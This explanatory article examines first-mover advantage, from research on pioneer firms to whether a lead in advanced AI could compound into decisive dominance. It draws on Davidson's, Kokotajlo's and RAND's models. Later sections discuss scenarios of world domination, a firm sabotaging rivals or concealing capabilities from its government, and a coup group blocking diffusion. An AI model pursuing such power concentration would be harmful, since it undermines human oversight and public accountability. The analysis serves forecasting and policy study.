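# First-mover advantage in transformative technology: how an early lead could be turned into lasting dominance

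## What is a first-mover advantage, and when does it become lasting dominance?

A first-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. It can be higher profit, a larger share of sales or a better chance of survival, and a firm may well gain one of these without the others. Management scholars have mostly studied these advantages in ordinary industries such as memory chips, photocopiers and money market funds. The question is bigger for a technology such as electricity or artificial intelligence, which changes most of an economy and for which the first mover may be a country.

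The first mover, or leader, is the company or country that first reaches the technology's frontier, and the followers are those behind it. The leader's head start normally begins as a temporary lead, one that would shrink if the leader just kept working as before. Followers catch up through diffusion, the spread of a technology by copying, trade, hiring, publication or espionage. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to turn its temporary lead, while it lasts, into an advantage that diffusion does not erode.

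### Where an early advantage comes from

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, traced the benefits of pioneering to three sources: technological leadership, pre-emption of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs. *Entry Timing Advantages*, a later survey, calls this the most widely accepted classification, though other scholars use different ones, for example dividing the advantages by whether they lie with the producer or the consumer.

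Technological leadership comes partly from practice. A bakery that has made a new kind of loaf for a year wastes less flour per loaf than a shop that starts today. Economists call this fall in cost with experience the learning curve. Technological leadership also comes from winning patent races. A firm may build a patent thicket, a dense set of overlapping patents that a newcomer must license or avoid. A leader can also use its profits to stay ahead. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes how Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, when it had most of the market and little price competition, and invested those profits in being first with the next generation.

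Pre-emption means acquiring a scarce asset early, so that later arrivals must pay more for it or do without. For example, a café might lease the only corner shop beside a railway station. The asset can also be a raw material or, according to Lieberman and Montgomery, a place in the customer's mind, which they think may matter most of all. Pre-emption starts to become foreclosure when it goes beyond meeting the buyer's own needs and keeps rivals out of the market. The café would be foreclosing if, besides the corner shop where it serves coffee, it leased the three empty shops next door and left them shut.

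The third source of advantage is buyers' switching costs, meaning the money, time or compatibility a user loses by changing supplier. An office that has trained twenty people on one accounting program will hesitate to buy another, even a cheaper one. Some switching costs arise on their own, and companies create others deliberately, as airlines do with frequent flyer schemes. When switching costs are high enough, they cause lock-in, where users keep a technology even if a better one exists.

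In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added a fourth source, network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A messaging app is worthless if nobody else uses it, and hard to give up once all of a user's friends are on it. This resembles a switching cost, but the user cannot remove it just by spending money or time, because the friends would have to move as well.

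None of these sources of advantage works automatically. Lieberman and Montgomery advise being suspicious of any claim to a first-mover advantage without a plausible mechanism in the specific case. They also warn that a pioneer may prosper mainly because of the skill that allowed it to be first, rather than because of its timing.

### What going first costs

The pioneer has to teach buyers what the product is for, build the infrastructure and finance the research that shows which approaches fail. Followers get the benefits cheaply because knowledge spreads when staff change jobs, researchers publish, customers talk and competitors take the product apart. Lieberman and Montgomery report the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they had duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four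 years. Manufacturing methods are easier to hide than products, but Lieberman found that in 39 chemical industries these methods spread well enough for latecomers to enter despite strong learning curves.

Uncertainty also helps followers. In many industries, firms try several designs until most of the market settles on one, the "dominant design". A follower that enters then can skip the experiments, whereas the pioneer may have invested in a design that lost.

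A pioneer can also lose its lead when its product becomes obsolete. Digital Equipment Corporation led the market for minicomputers and failed when personal computers arrived. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but became marginal once banks needed computer systems that could transfer funds electronically. Skill at preventing imitation does not protect the pioneer in such cases, because the rival replaces the product rather than copying it. Success can increase the danger, because an incumbent with expensive factories and a profitable product has reasons to delay the replacement that a newcomer does not have.

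Lieberman and Montgomery judge that the forces favouring followers are often stronger than those favouring pioneers, so pioneering is on balance unattractive in many markets. Lieberman now thinks that being first is better "in some circumstances" and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Studies of how pioneers have fared give mixed results.

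### What makes a technology transformative

Economists call inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer "general-purpose technologies". *AI and the Economy* (2026) defines these as technologies that apply across industries, keep improving, and make other innovations possible or more useful, and it finds all three traits in AI. Some historians place the agricultural and industrial revolutions above this level. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that electricity and the internal combustion engine did not by themselves change the nature of civilisation as farming did, or move measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution. A technology may therefore be transformative in a weaker or a stronger sense, and claims about what its leader stands to gain depend heavily on which sense is meant.

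Even in the weaker sense, the stakes go beyond market share. The firm that pioneers a better disposable nappy wins part of the nappy market, but a general-purpose technology has its greatest economic effect through the further inventions it enables in medicine, finance, transport and science. Whoever has it first also gets a head start on those inventions. A country gets a head start in weapons and intelligence gathering too. If the technology helps with research, as AI does, it may also speed up its own improvement.

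But generality also has a drawback for the leader. A technology that every industry wants to use has to be sold or shown to many people, and knowledge can leak through any of them. Every large rival also has a reason to pay for a copy. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether a lead in advanced AI would compound or fade. AI is unusually dependent on physical resources because it runs on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and operate AI systems, and followers cannot copy a data centre the way they can copy an idea.

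### Temporary leads, contestable positions and durable dominance

A head start can have three outcomes. It may disappear as followers learn. It may turn into a profitable but contestable position, where the leader earns more than its rivals, possibly for decades, but a challenger with a better product or enough money could still displace it. Samsung, for example, held a valuable position in memory chips but had to win it again with every generation. Or the head start may become durable dominance, which followers cannot contest within the period that matters, even with great effort.

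Market share is a poor guide to whether an early lead has become lasting dominance. A company with 90% of sales may keep them only by cutting its prices every year because it fears new competitors, in which case its position is still contestable. The relevant evidence is what happens when a capable rival seriously tries to displace it.

Lieberman and Montgomery write that "all advantages erode". Taken literally, this means that no dominance lasts, which is probably true over a long enough time. But the period that matters is often much shorter. Twenty years of uncontested control could be enough to set technical standards, write the rules of an industry or settle a conflict between states, and losing the lead later would not undo those things.

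A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder chooses to do so. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which AI capability, AI deployment and investment reinforce one another so strongly that the gap between leader and follower keeps widening, and no feasible policy by the follower restores the balance in time. The advantage is one of resources, and it does not imply that the leader coerces anyone or that the regime is permanent.

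According to Sytsma, a decisive strategic advantage can produce a decisive economic advantage, but a modest lead can also grow into a decisive economic advantage without military superiority. He leaves open whether that economic advantage would then turn into political power. Durable dominance is a broader term than either, since a company might have it in a single market and have no power over anyone outside that market.

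How decisive an advantage is depends on both the opposition and the holder. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction because the dominant party has to be safe from attack afterwards. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay, gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill nearly everyone except a chosen few, which a terrorist group might use but a democracy would not. The essay therefore departs from Bostrom and counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder could plausibly bring itself to use it.

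### Firms and states

Even a firm far ahead of its rivals is subject to government. Courts can void its contracts, competition authorities can block its mergers or break it up, and a legislature can change the law under which it owns its assets. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used numbers to make this point in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If a team with a budget of a billion dollars became ten thousand times more productive, its output would be worth about ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of the world's. With a thousandfold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

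The billion-dollar figure is out of date. Sytsma puts global spending on cloud infrastructure alone at roughly $410 billion a year in late 2025, so the leading firms together start from a far higher base and would need to grow by a smaller multiple. The rest of the argument holds up better, because a data centre stands on some state's territory and draws power from its grid. A firm cannot defy that state's government, but it can try to win it over. If it succeeds, the result may be regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

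A private actor could also avoid being stopped by the state, at least in principle, by keeping its capabilities secret. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates capabilities that work when everyone knows of them, like a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while hidden, like a drone swarm that an AI laboratory conceals from its own government. Usually only states can hold the first kind, so a private actor has to stay hidden until it acts. The essay infers that covert capabilities tend to do more harm, because their owner cannot gain anything just by threatening to use them.

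The obstacles to a state's lasting dominance are other states. No court with its own police has authority over states, and a leading country can change its domestic law to suit its industry. But rival states have means that no competing firm has. They can withhold chips and materials, keep the leader's products out of their own and allied markets, steal the technology, or attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports an argument from another work, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that governments which believe in decisive strategic advantage would have a strong incentive to strike the leader's AI projects, by hacking or with weapons, before the leader gained such an advantage. If this is right, the prospect of dominance makes it harder to achieve. The threat of nuclear retaliation also constrains the leader, which risks losing its own cities unless it can disarm its opponents completely.

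States also have to guess one another's intentions. A RAND newsletter compares the position of the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot make binding promises may each make choices that leave both worse off. Each country may race towards advanced AI because it fears the other will gain a decisive edge, although both might prefer to manage the risks together. Competing firms face some of the same pressure, but a government can impose a rule on all of them at once.

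### Four questions to ask of any asset

In the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman calls pre-emption appealing in theory but says that it seldom confers a large advantage in practice. Anyone who thinks that power stations, minerals, orbits or patents could make a lead last therefore needs to show that the asset is scarce, that the leader can hold it against rivals, that rivals can't substitute something else for it, and that the leader's hold on it will outlast the original lead.

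The station café's corner shop passes some of these tests and fails others. It is scarce because the station has only one, and a lease that the courts will enforce keeps competitors out of it. But a rival can put a coffee cart on the platform, and the lease ends in five years.

Scarcity is easy to overrate because a shortage raises prices, which brings in new supply. A two-year shortage is a serious problem for a follower that is one year behind, but it matters little to one that can wait.

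Firms and states hold assets in different ways. A firm relies mostly on property rights and contracts, so its hold is only as secure as the law and the government's willingness to enforce it. In places that belong to no country, such as the high seas or outer space, a state's claim lasts only if other states accept it or the state can defend it.

Many firms have lost strong positions to substitutes. Lieberman and Montgomery mention Transitron, a semiconductor company that paid too little attention as the industry moved from germanium to silicon, a much more common element. Control of germanium would not have helped for long. A substitute also doesn't have to be as good as the original, since a follower that can manage with something slower or more expensive can still compete.

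The last question is whether the hold outlasts the lead, which distinguishes lasting dominance from temporary success. Some assets lose their value about as fast as the lead fades. Sytsma notes that data centres and other AI hardware may depreciate quickly, in which case a stockpile of today's chips would be worth little against a rival with the next generation. Other assets gain value with use, as a network does when people join it. A leader may also use one asset to build another before the first loses its value. For example, by the time a firm's patent expires, it may have customers who cannot easily leave.

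## Have the firms that came first usually stayed ahead?

Firms that came first have often held a larger share of their market than firms that followed, at least for a time. The evidence that they earned more in the long run is much weaker, and many of them disappeared. Researchers were slow to notice this because their data mostly left out firms that had disappeared.

In the 1980s most of the evidence came from two databases. PIMS, short for Profit Impact of Market Strategy, relied on one person in each business to classify it as a pioneer, an early follower or a late entrant. ASSESSOR relied on one person in each firm to give the year it had entered the market. In both, pioneers appeared to have a large advantage. Pioneers in PIMS held 29% of their markets on average, about twice the share of late entrants, and almost half of them were market leaders. Researchers using ASSESSOR estimated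 that the second firm to enter would get 71% of the pioneer's market share, and the third 58%.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* that both databases covered only firms that still existed. This causes survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. For example, a survey of people who have run a restaurant for twenty years will make restaurants look like a safe investment, because it leaves out the owners who went bankrupt.

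The databases also depended on what firms believed about their own past. In PIMS, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, including competitors in the same product category. Once the real pioneer has been gone for a few decades, a successful follower may sincerely think it was first.

Golder and Tellis therefore relied on accounts written while each market was forming. They used 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. To show how much hindsight can distort, they quote a 1960s financial magazine that praised Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the great success story among restaurant chains. A modern reader would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

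They could identify the first seller in 36 of the categories. For each, they also identified the early market leader, the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers in the older databases | Pioneers in the historical records | Early market leaders in the historical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |
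| Failed | left out | 47% | 8% |

Survivorship bias explains about half of the gap between 30% and 10%. The pioneers that were still selling had an average share of 19%, and counting the failed ones at zero brings the average down to 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to misidentified pioneers. Researchers had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, for instance, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier. Pampers came 11 years after a disposable nappy called Chux.

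The early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Their 28% share is so close to the databases' figure for pioneers that Golder and Tellis suspected that the survey data mixed up the two groups. They thought the early leaders did well because these firms had committed large resources to building the market.

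That comparison is biased against pioneers. It sets every first attempt against early market leaders, which had by definition already beaten their rivals. A fairer test would also count the followers that failed, such as most of the dozens of companies that entered the personal computer market alongside Apple. But Golder and Tellis also chose many of their categories in ways that favoured pioneers. Twelve came from a list of brands that had stayed at or near the top for sixty years, and another seven had famous pioneers.

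Lieberman and Montgomery object to how the study defined its markets. It lists Xerox as a follower in copying machines, behind 3M, but they regard Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis's general answer was that if researchers can define markets narrowly enough, every successful firm becomes the pioneer of its own market, and the theory can never be proven wrong. Reclassifying copying machines, one of 36 categories, would change the failure rate by less than three percentage points.

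Some brands did lead their markets for decades. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* published a list of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923, and 19 of them were still first. But of the 12 that Golder and Tellis could trace back to the start of the market, only Crisco shortening had been the pioneer. Gillette, Kodak and Coca-Cola had all entered markets that someone else had opened.

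### Market share, profit and survival

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, examined whether researchers' methods affected whether they found a first-mover advantage. Of the 66 statistical tests they examined, 54 supported one, according to Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*. Tests that used market share were far more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. Tests were also far more likely to find one if they covered hand-picked industries or ignored the strength of competing firms. The data suggested that tests with none of these questionable practices would find an advantage no more often than by chance.

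Measuring success by market share favours pioneers, because the first seller starts with the whole market and keeps some of that share for a while whether or not the business makes money. Gomez and colleagues estimated that, among mobile phone operators, about 93% of a difference in market share carried over from one period to the next, compared with 72% of a difference in profit margin.

VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that survivorship bias affected the results. This seems to contradict Golder and Tellis, but the two findings may be compatible. Leaving out failed firms makes pioneers look more successful than they were, but it does the same for followers, so the difference between the groups may not change much. In a review cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, Kalyanaram and colleagues concluded that order of entry was unrelated to long-term survival. If so, the 47% failure rate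 is better evidence that new markets are dangerous than that it is worse to enter them first.

The most informative study on profit, Boulding and Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (2003), found that pioneers made more money than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. Customers continued to favour the pioneers, but the pioneers' higher costs more than cancelled the benefit. In later work, Boulding and Christen traced the higher costs partly to imitation and to "vintage effects", the disadvantage of having built with older technology.

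Boulding and Christen used PIMS data, so their pioneers were surviving businesses that had classified themselves. Both faults tend to make pioneers look better, so the average long-run disadvantage in these data is more striking. Going first could still have been sensible, because a firm may prefer 12 good years now to a higher profit later. Patent protection, a strong market position and customers who had little to learn about the product each helped pioneers, and together they could make the profit advantage last.

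### When the technology or the market moves quickly

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that for every study proving first-mover advantages there was another disproving them. This is an exaggeration, given VanderWerf and Mahon's count, but the conflicting findings explain why researchers moved from asking whether pioneers win to asking under what conditions they do.

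In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) proposed two such conditions: how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. Slow change in both helps the pioneer. Rapid technical change makes the pioneer's experience and equipment obsolete and lets followers start with better technology. Rapid market growth brings in new customers whom followers can win without taking any from the pioneer, so the pioneer's locked-in users become a smaller share of the market even if none of them leave.

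Fast technical change is also hard on a pioneer when buyers are slow to arrive. According to an article on the business news site Zawya, early entrants in this situation face years of flat sales and losses while newcomers keep entering with improvements, and only a very well-funded company could last.

Suarez and Lanzolla's argument was theoretical, but later evidence mostly supports it. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites a study of security software, a turbulent industry, that found no first-mover advantage. It also cites research on hard disks, where early entry helped only pioneers with strong technology. Pioneers with weak technology were less likely to survive than other firms, including late entrants.

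European mobile phone operators provide a more direct test because they went through both kinds of change at once. Between 1998 and 2008, mobile subscriptions rose from about 30 to just over 100 per 100 people, and operators moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. Gomez and colleagues followed 65 operators in 19 countries. They counted the first operator to enter each country as the first mover, or the first two if they entered within six months of each other.

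The pioneers' operating margin, before depreciation, rose from 37% of sales at the start of the period to 39% at the end, while the followers' rose from 4% to 28%. Some of the followers' gain would be expected of any young company as it grows, so the researchers used a statistical model to isolate the effect of 3G. They estimated that its arrival cut the pioneers' advantage in profit margin from 4.44 to 1.58 percentage points, and their advantage in market share from 1.39 to 1.27. The margin estimates are smaller than the raw gap partly because the model separates out whatever carried over from the previous period.

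When 3G arrived, the pioneers' profit advantage shrank by about two thirds and their market share advantage barely changed, although UCLA Anderson Review describes both as having disappeared. Fast market growth reduced the pioneers' market share advantage but had no significant effect on their profit advantage.

The move to 3G was a fairly easy test for pioneers, because they and their followers could adopt the same standard and each country had only two to five operators. A pioneer is in more danger when it cannot make the change. Polaroid, for example, invested early in digital imaging but still missed the move away from film.

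### What researchers may never be able to measure

Marvin Lieberman, whose 1988 paper with David Montgomery prompted much of this research, never published an empirical study of first movers. He and Montgomery instead kept criticising the field. After their 1988 paper won a prize, they wrote *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), in which they rejected findings based on market share alone and called for more research on fast followers. In their last joint review, in 2013, they found many of the same problems still unsolved.

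In 2026, Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He advises giant companies to be fast followers, entering soon after the pioneer with more resources. A small startup has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche in one. He doubts that anyone should plan to be a late follower.

He also thinks some of the questions he raised in 1988 may be unanswerable. He once tried to study the internet companies of the 1990s and gave up. It is unclear whether two firms that enter two days apart are both first movers, or whether a firm counts if it is first only in a niche. Researchers could settle this by agreeing on definitions, but their answers would depend partly on the definitions they chose.

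Failed pioneers are harder to identify, because some left no record. Golder and Tellis admit that other firms may have preceded some of the pioneers they identified. Those earlier firms probably failed, which would make the true failure rate higher than 47%.

Separating timing from skill may be harder still. When radio manufacturers moved into television, the larger and more experienced ones entered earlier and went on to dominate the industry, according to research that Fosfuri and colleagues cite. They might have won because they were early or because they already knew how to make and sell radios. To find out, a researcher would need to know how the same firms would have done if they had waited. Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed in 2023 that studies make this comparison, but researchers have to estimate how an early firm would have done by waiting, since nobody can observe it.

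### What carries over to AI

The finding about fast technical change applies most directly to AI, because both the technology and its use are growing quickly. The evidence suggests that pioneers have little protection in such conditions. Followers in general have also become faster. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations, which found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

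The evidence on whether network effects help pioneers is mixed. In a study of 45 office products and household durables, also cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average. But they lengthened it for larger pioneers and for those with more radical or more technologically intensive products, a description that fits the leading AI developers. Compatibility with existing products also matters. CBS's original colour television system failed largely because existing black-and-white sets could not receive its broadcasts, and colour became widespread only with RCA's compatible system.

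It is also unclear whether today's AI leaders are more like Golder and Tellis's pioneers or their early market leaders, more than half of which were still ahead decades later. A company that builds on other people's discoveries and spends heavily as the market takes off looks more like an early market leader.

The averages are less useful for judging the risk of lasting dominance. An 11% chance of staying on top would discourage most entrepreneurs, but a similar chance that one company or country would keep control of a transformative technology would be serious. The true chance for AI could be far higher or lower, because it can't be estimated from a sample that includes consumer products such as chewing gum and dandruff shampoo.

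These studies are also weak evidence about states. Unlike a failed brand, which leaves the market, a state that falls behind can keep paying to catch up for reasons other than profit.

The largest difference is that AI may speed up its own development. Gomez and colleagues treated 3G as an outside shock that reached every operator. An AI developer whose models do much of its research could produce the next generation itself, before its rivals have anything similar. Rapid technical change would then help the leader, at least until the followers' own models could do the same work.

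## Would a lead in advanced AI grow or fade?

A lead in advanced AI would grow if AI helped the leader improve faster than followers could copy its advances, and would fade if copying were faster. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, mostly because they make different guesses about how quickly the technology would spread. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the work people do.

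### Why the largest economy might pull away

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the one that starts eight times bigger stays eight times bigger. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He calls this superexponential growth and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

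He illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Under this equation, the economy's yearly growth rate is k times its current size, so doubling its size doubles that rate.

Suppose that country A produces $60 trillion a year, country B produces $40 trillion, and k is 0.001. A starts out growing at 6% a year and B at 4%.

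| Years from start | A's output ($ trillion) | B's output ($ trillion) | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later A's output would be infinite, so no real economy could follow the equation to that point. Davidson's argument requires only that output double every couple of years at some point. He thinks that at the limits of technology it might double in weeks.

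B follows the same path as A, always exactly eight years and four months behind. The gap in output becomes enormous because A can do much more in eight years later on than it could in eight years at the start.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

A country that trades also draws on its partners' output, so the growth equation applies to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone alone, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share through AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A quarter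 share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. This assumes that every country would lose about the same proportion, but a country that lost its supply of chipmaking machines might be hurt much more than the country that makes them. Davidson adds that the leading country could withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

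Members of a bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world might also choose not to, for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson does not find this argument very convincing, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

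### Why diffusion is the strongest objection

A lead in advanced AI could fade because followers can learn from the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had already developed. According to Davidson, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 alone made similar systems much easier for others to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

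A bloc that is large, patient and united can overcome the other three objections, but to stop diffusion its government would also have to act against its own companies. An AI system can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI firms would compete to sell their services abroad. For example, workers in a German factory might follow an American system's instructions to build a new kind of robot. Those robots, and the next generation that they built, would be in Germany. If the US government banned such sales, American AI companies would lose much of their revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese rivals.

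Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He can imagine the United States and its allies doing this by extending their export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries, or a small group doing it after seizing power in a coup. He adds that a country far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming unowned resources, especially in space.

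### Leads measured in ideas and leads measured in time

Davidson's argument depends on very fast growth. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a company or country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage through gradual, continuous progress. He reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough during the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common. He also thought a leader could keep such a lead by hoarding its ideas, since a project with more ideas finds new ones faster.

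In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals discover 50 ideas a year, they need two years to catch up. If AI raises that to 500 a year, the same 100-idea lead lasts only about ten weeks.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart, just as country B stays eight years behind country A. This case is favourable to the leader. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up both projects equally, like a wind pushing both cars. The distance between them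 then grows only a little, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. But he thought a single corporation could probably do so if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start. On this view, the length of the head start matters less than how much of the field's progress the leader makes and keeps to itself.

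### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

Diffusion is less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse to sell its technology more easily than a country can stop all its firms from selling theirs. Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world.

In his scenario, a company automates its own AI research before anyone else and gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It might prolong the monopoly by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. But thinking alone does not produce goods, so the company also needs more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, far too much to buy.

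The company would therefore have to build capital that copies itself, such as robots that build robots. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else has.

This result depends heavily on how fast the capital doubles. If it doubled every two months, the company would finish with about $23 trillion, less than 6% of what the rest of the world has. Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later added that he should have considered the more powerful AI that would follow a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, and that this makes the scenario more plausible. The company would also have to keep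 its government from intervening while it built an industrial base that it could use to make weapons.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson leaves the strength of diffusion open, while Sytsma's report for RAND treats it as an adjustable number. His model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and the hardware they have to run it (h). The gaps are logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

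- Change in x per year = φ + ax + βz
- Change in z per year = ξ + ρx + bz − τ(z − h)
- Change in h per year = ψ + μy + ch

The terms φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The other terms determine what happens after that.

The numbers a, b and c (Sytsma uses the Greek letter λ for all three) describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative number means that the gap closes as the follower copies the leader. If a is −0.14, for instance, the quality gap halves in about five years. A positive a means that the quality gap widens because better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

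The remaining terms connect the gaps. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI (β), and better AI gets wider use (ρ). The leader also spends some of its extra income, y, on hardware (μ). The term with τ holds back the spread of the leader's AI, but only when hardware runs short (z > h). In that case, h also replaces z in the equation for quality, because the leader can learn only from AI that it runs.

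If hardware is plentiful, investment adjusts quickly, and a and b are both negative, the gap widens when β × ρ is greater than a × b, which means that use and quality strengthen each other faster than diffusion weakens both.

Sytsma gives values for several imagined cases. In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and a and b are both −0.2. The gap widens even though the follower copies quickly, because βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04). In the "scaling wall", where AI progress slows down, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and a and b are both −0.25. The gap closes because βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625).

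A shortage of hardware can limit the leader's advantage. In the case that Sytsma calls a "stable gap", β × ρ is 0.08 and a × b is 0.0225, so the lead would grow without limit if the leader had all the hardware it wanted. Because the leader's hardware is limited, the gap stays bounded.

But a leader can also overcome the shortage by spending more. When hardware is short, the gap widens if β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ). In the stable gap scenario, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead fades. In the development flywheel scenario, where the leader invests more and learns more from use, they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead keeps growing. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. However much the leader earns, the moat depends on whether it can get enough power and chips.

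### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most parameter values at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap tended to close. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the rest, the gap widened so slowly that the leader's income was on average only 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

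Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel alone drove only two, because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it expands. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article on the results, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

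He then tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited to act until the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means slowing the leader's research and restricting its chips and other hardware. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, procurement rules and similar measures. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap.

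| Follower's policy | Intelligence explosion? | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Followers did better when they acted early. During an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started while the gap was still small.

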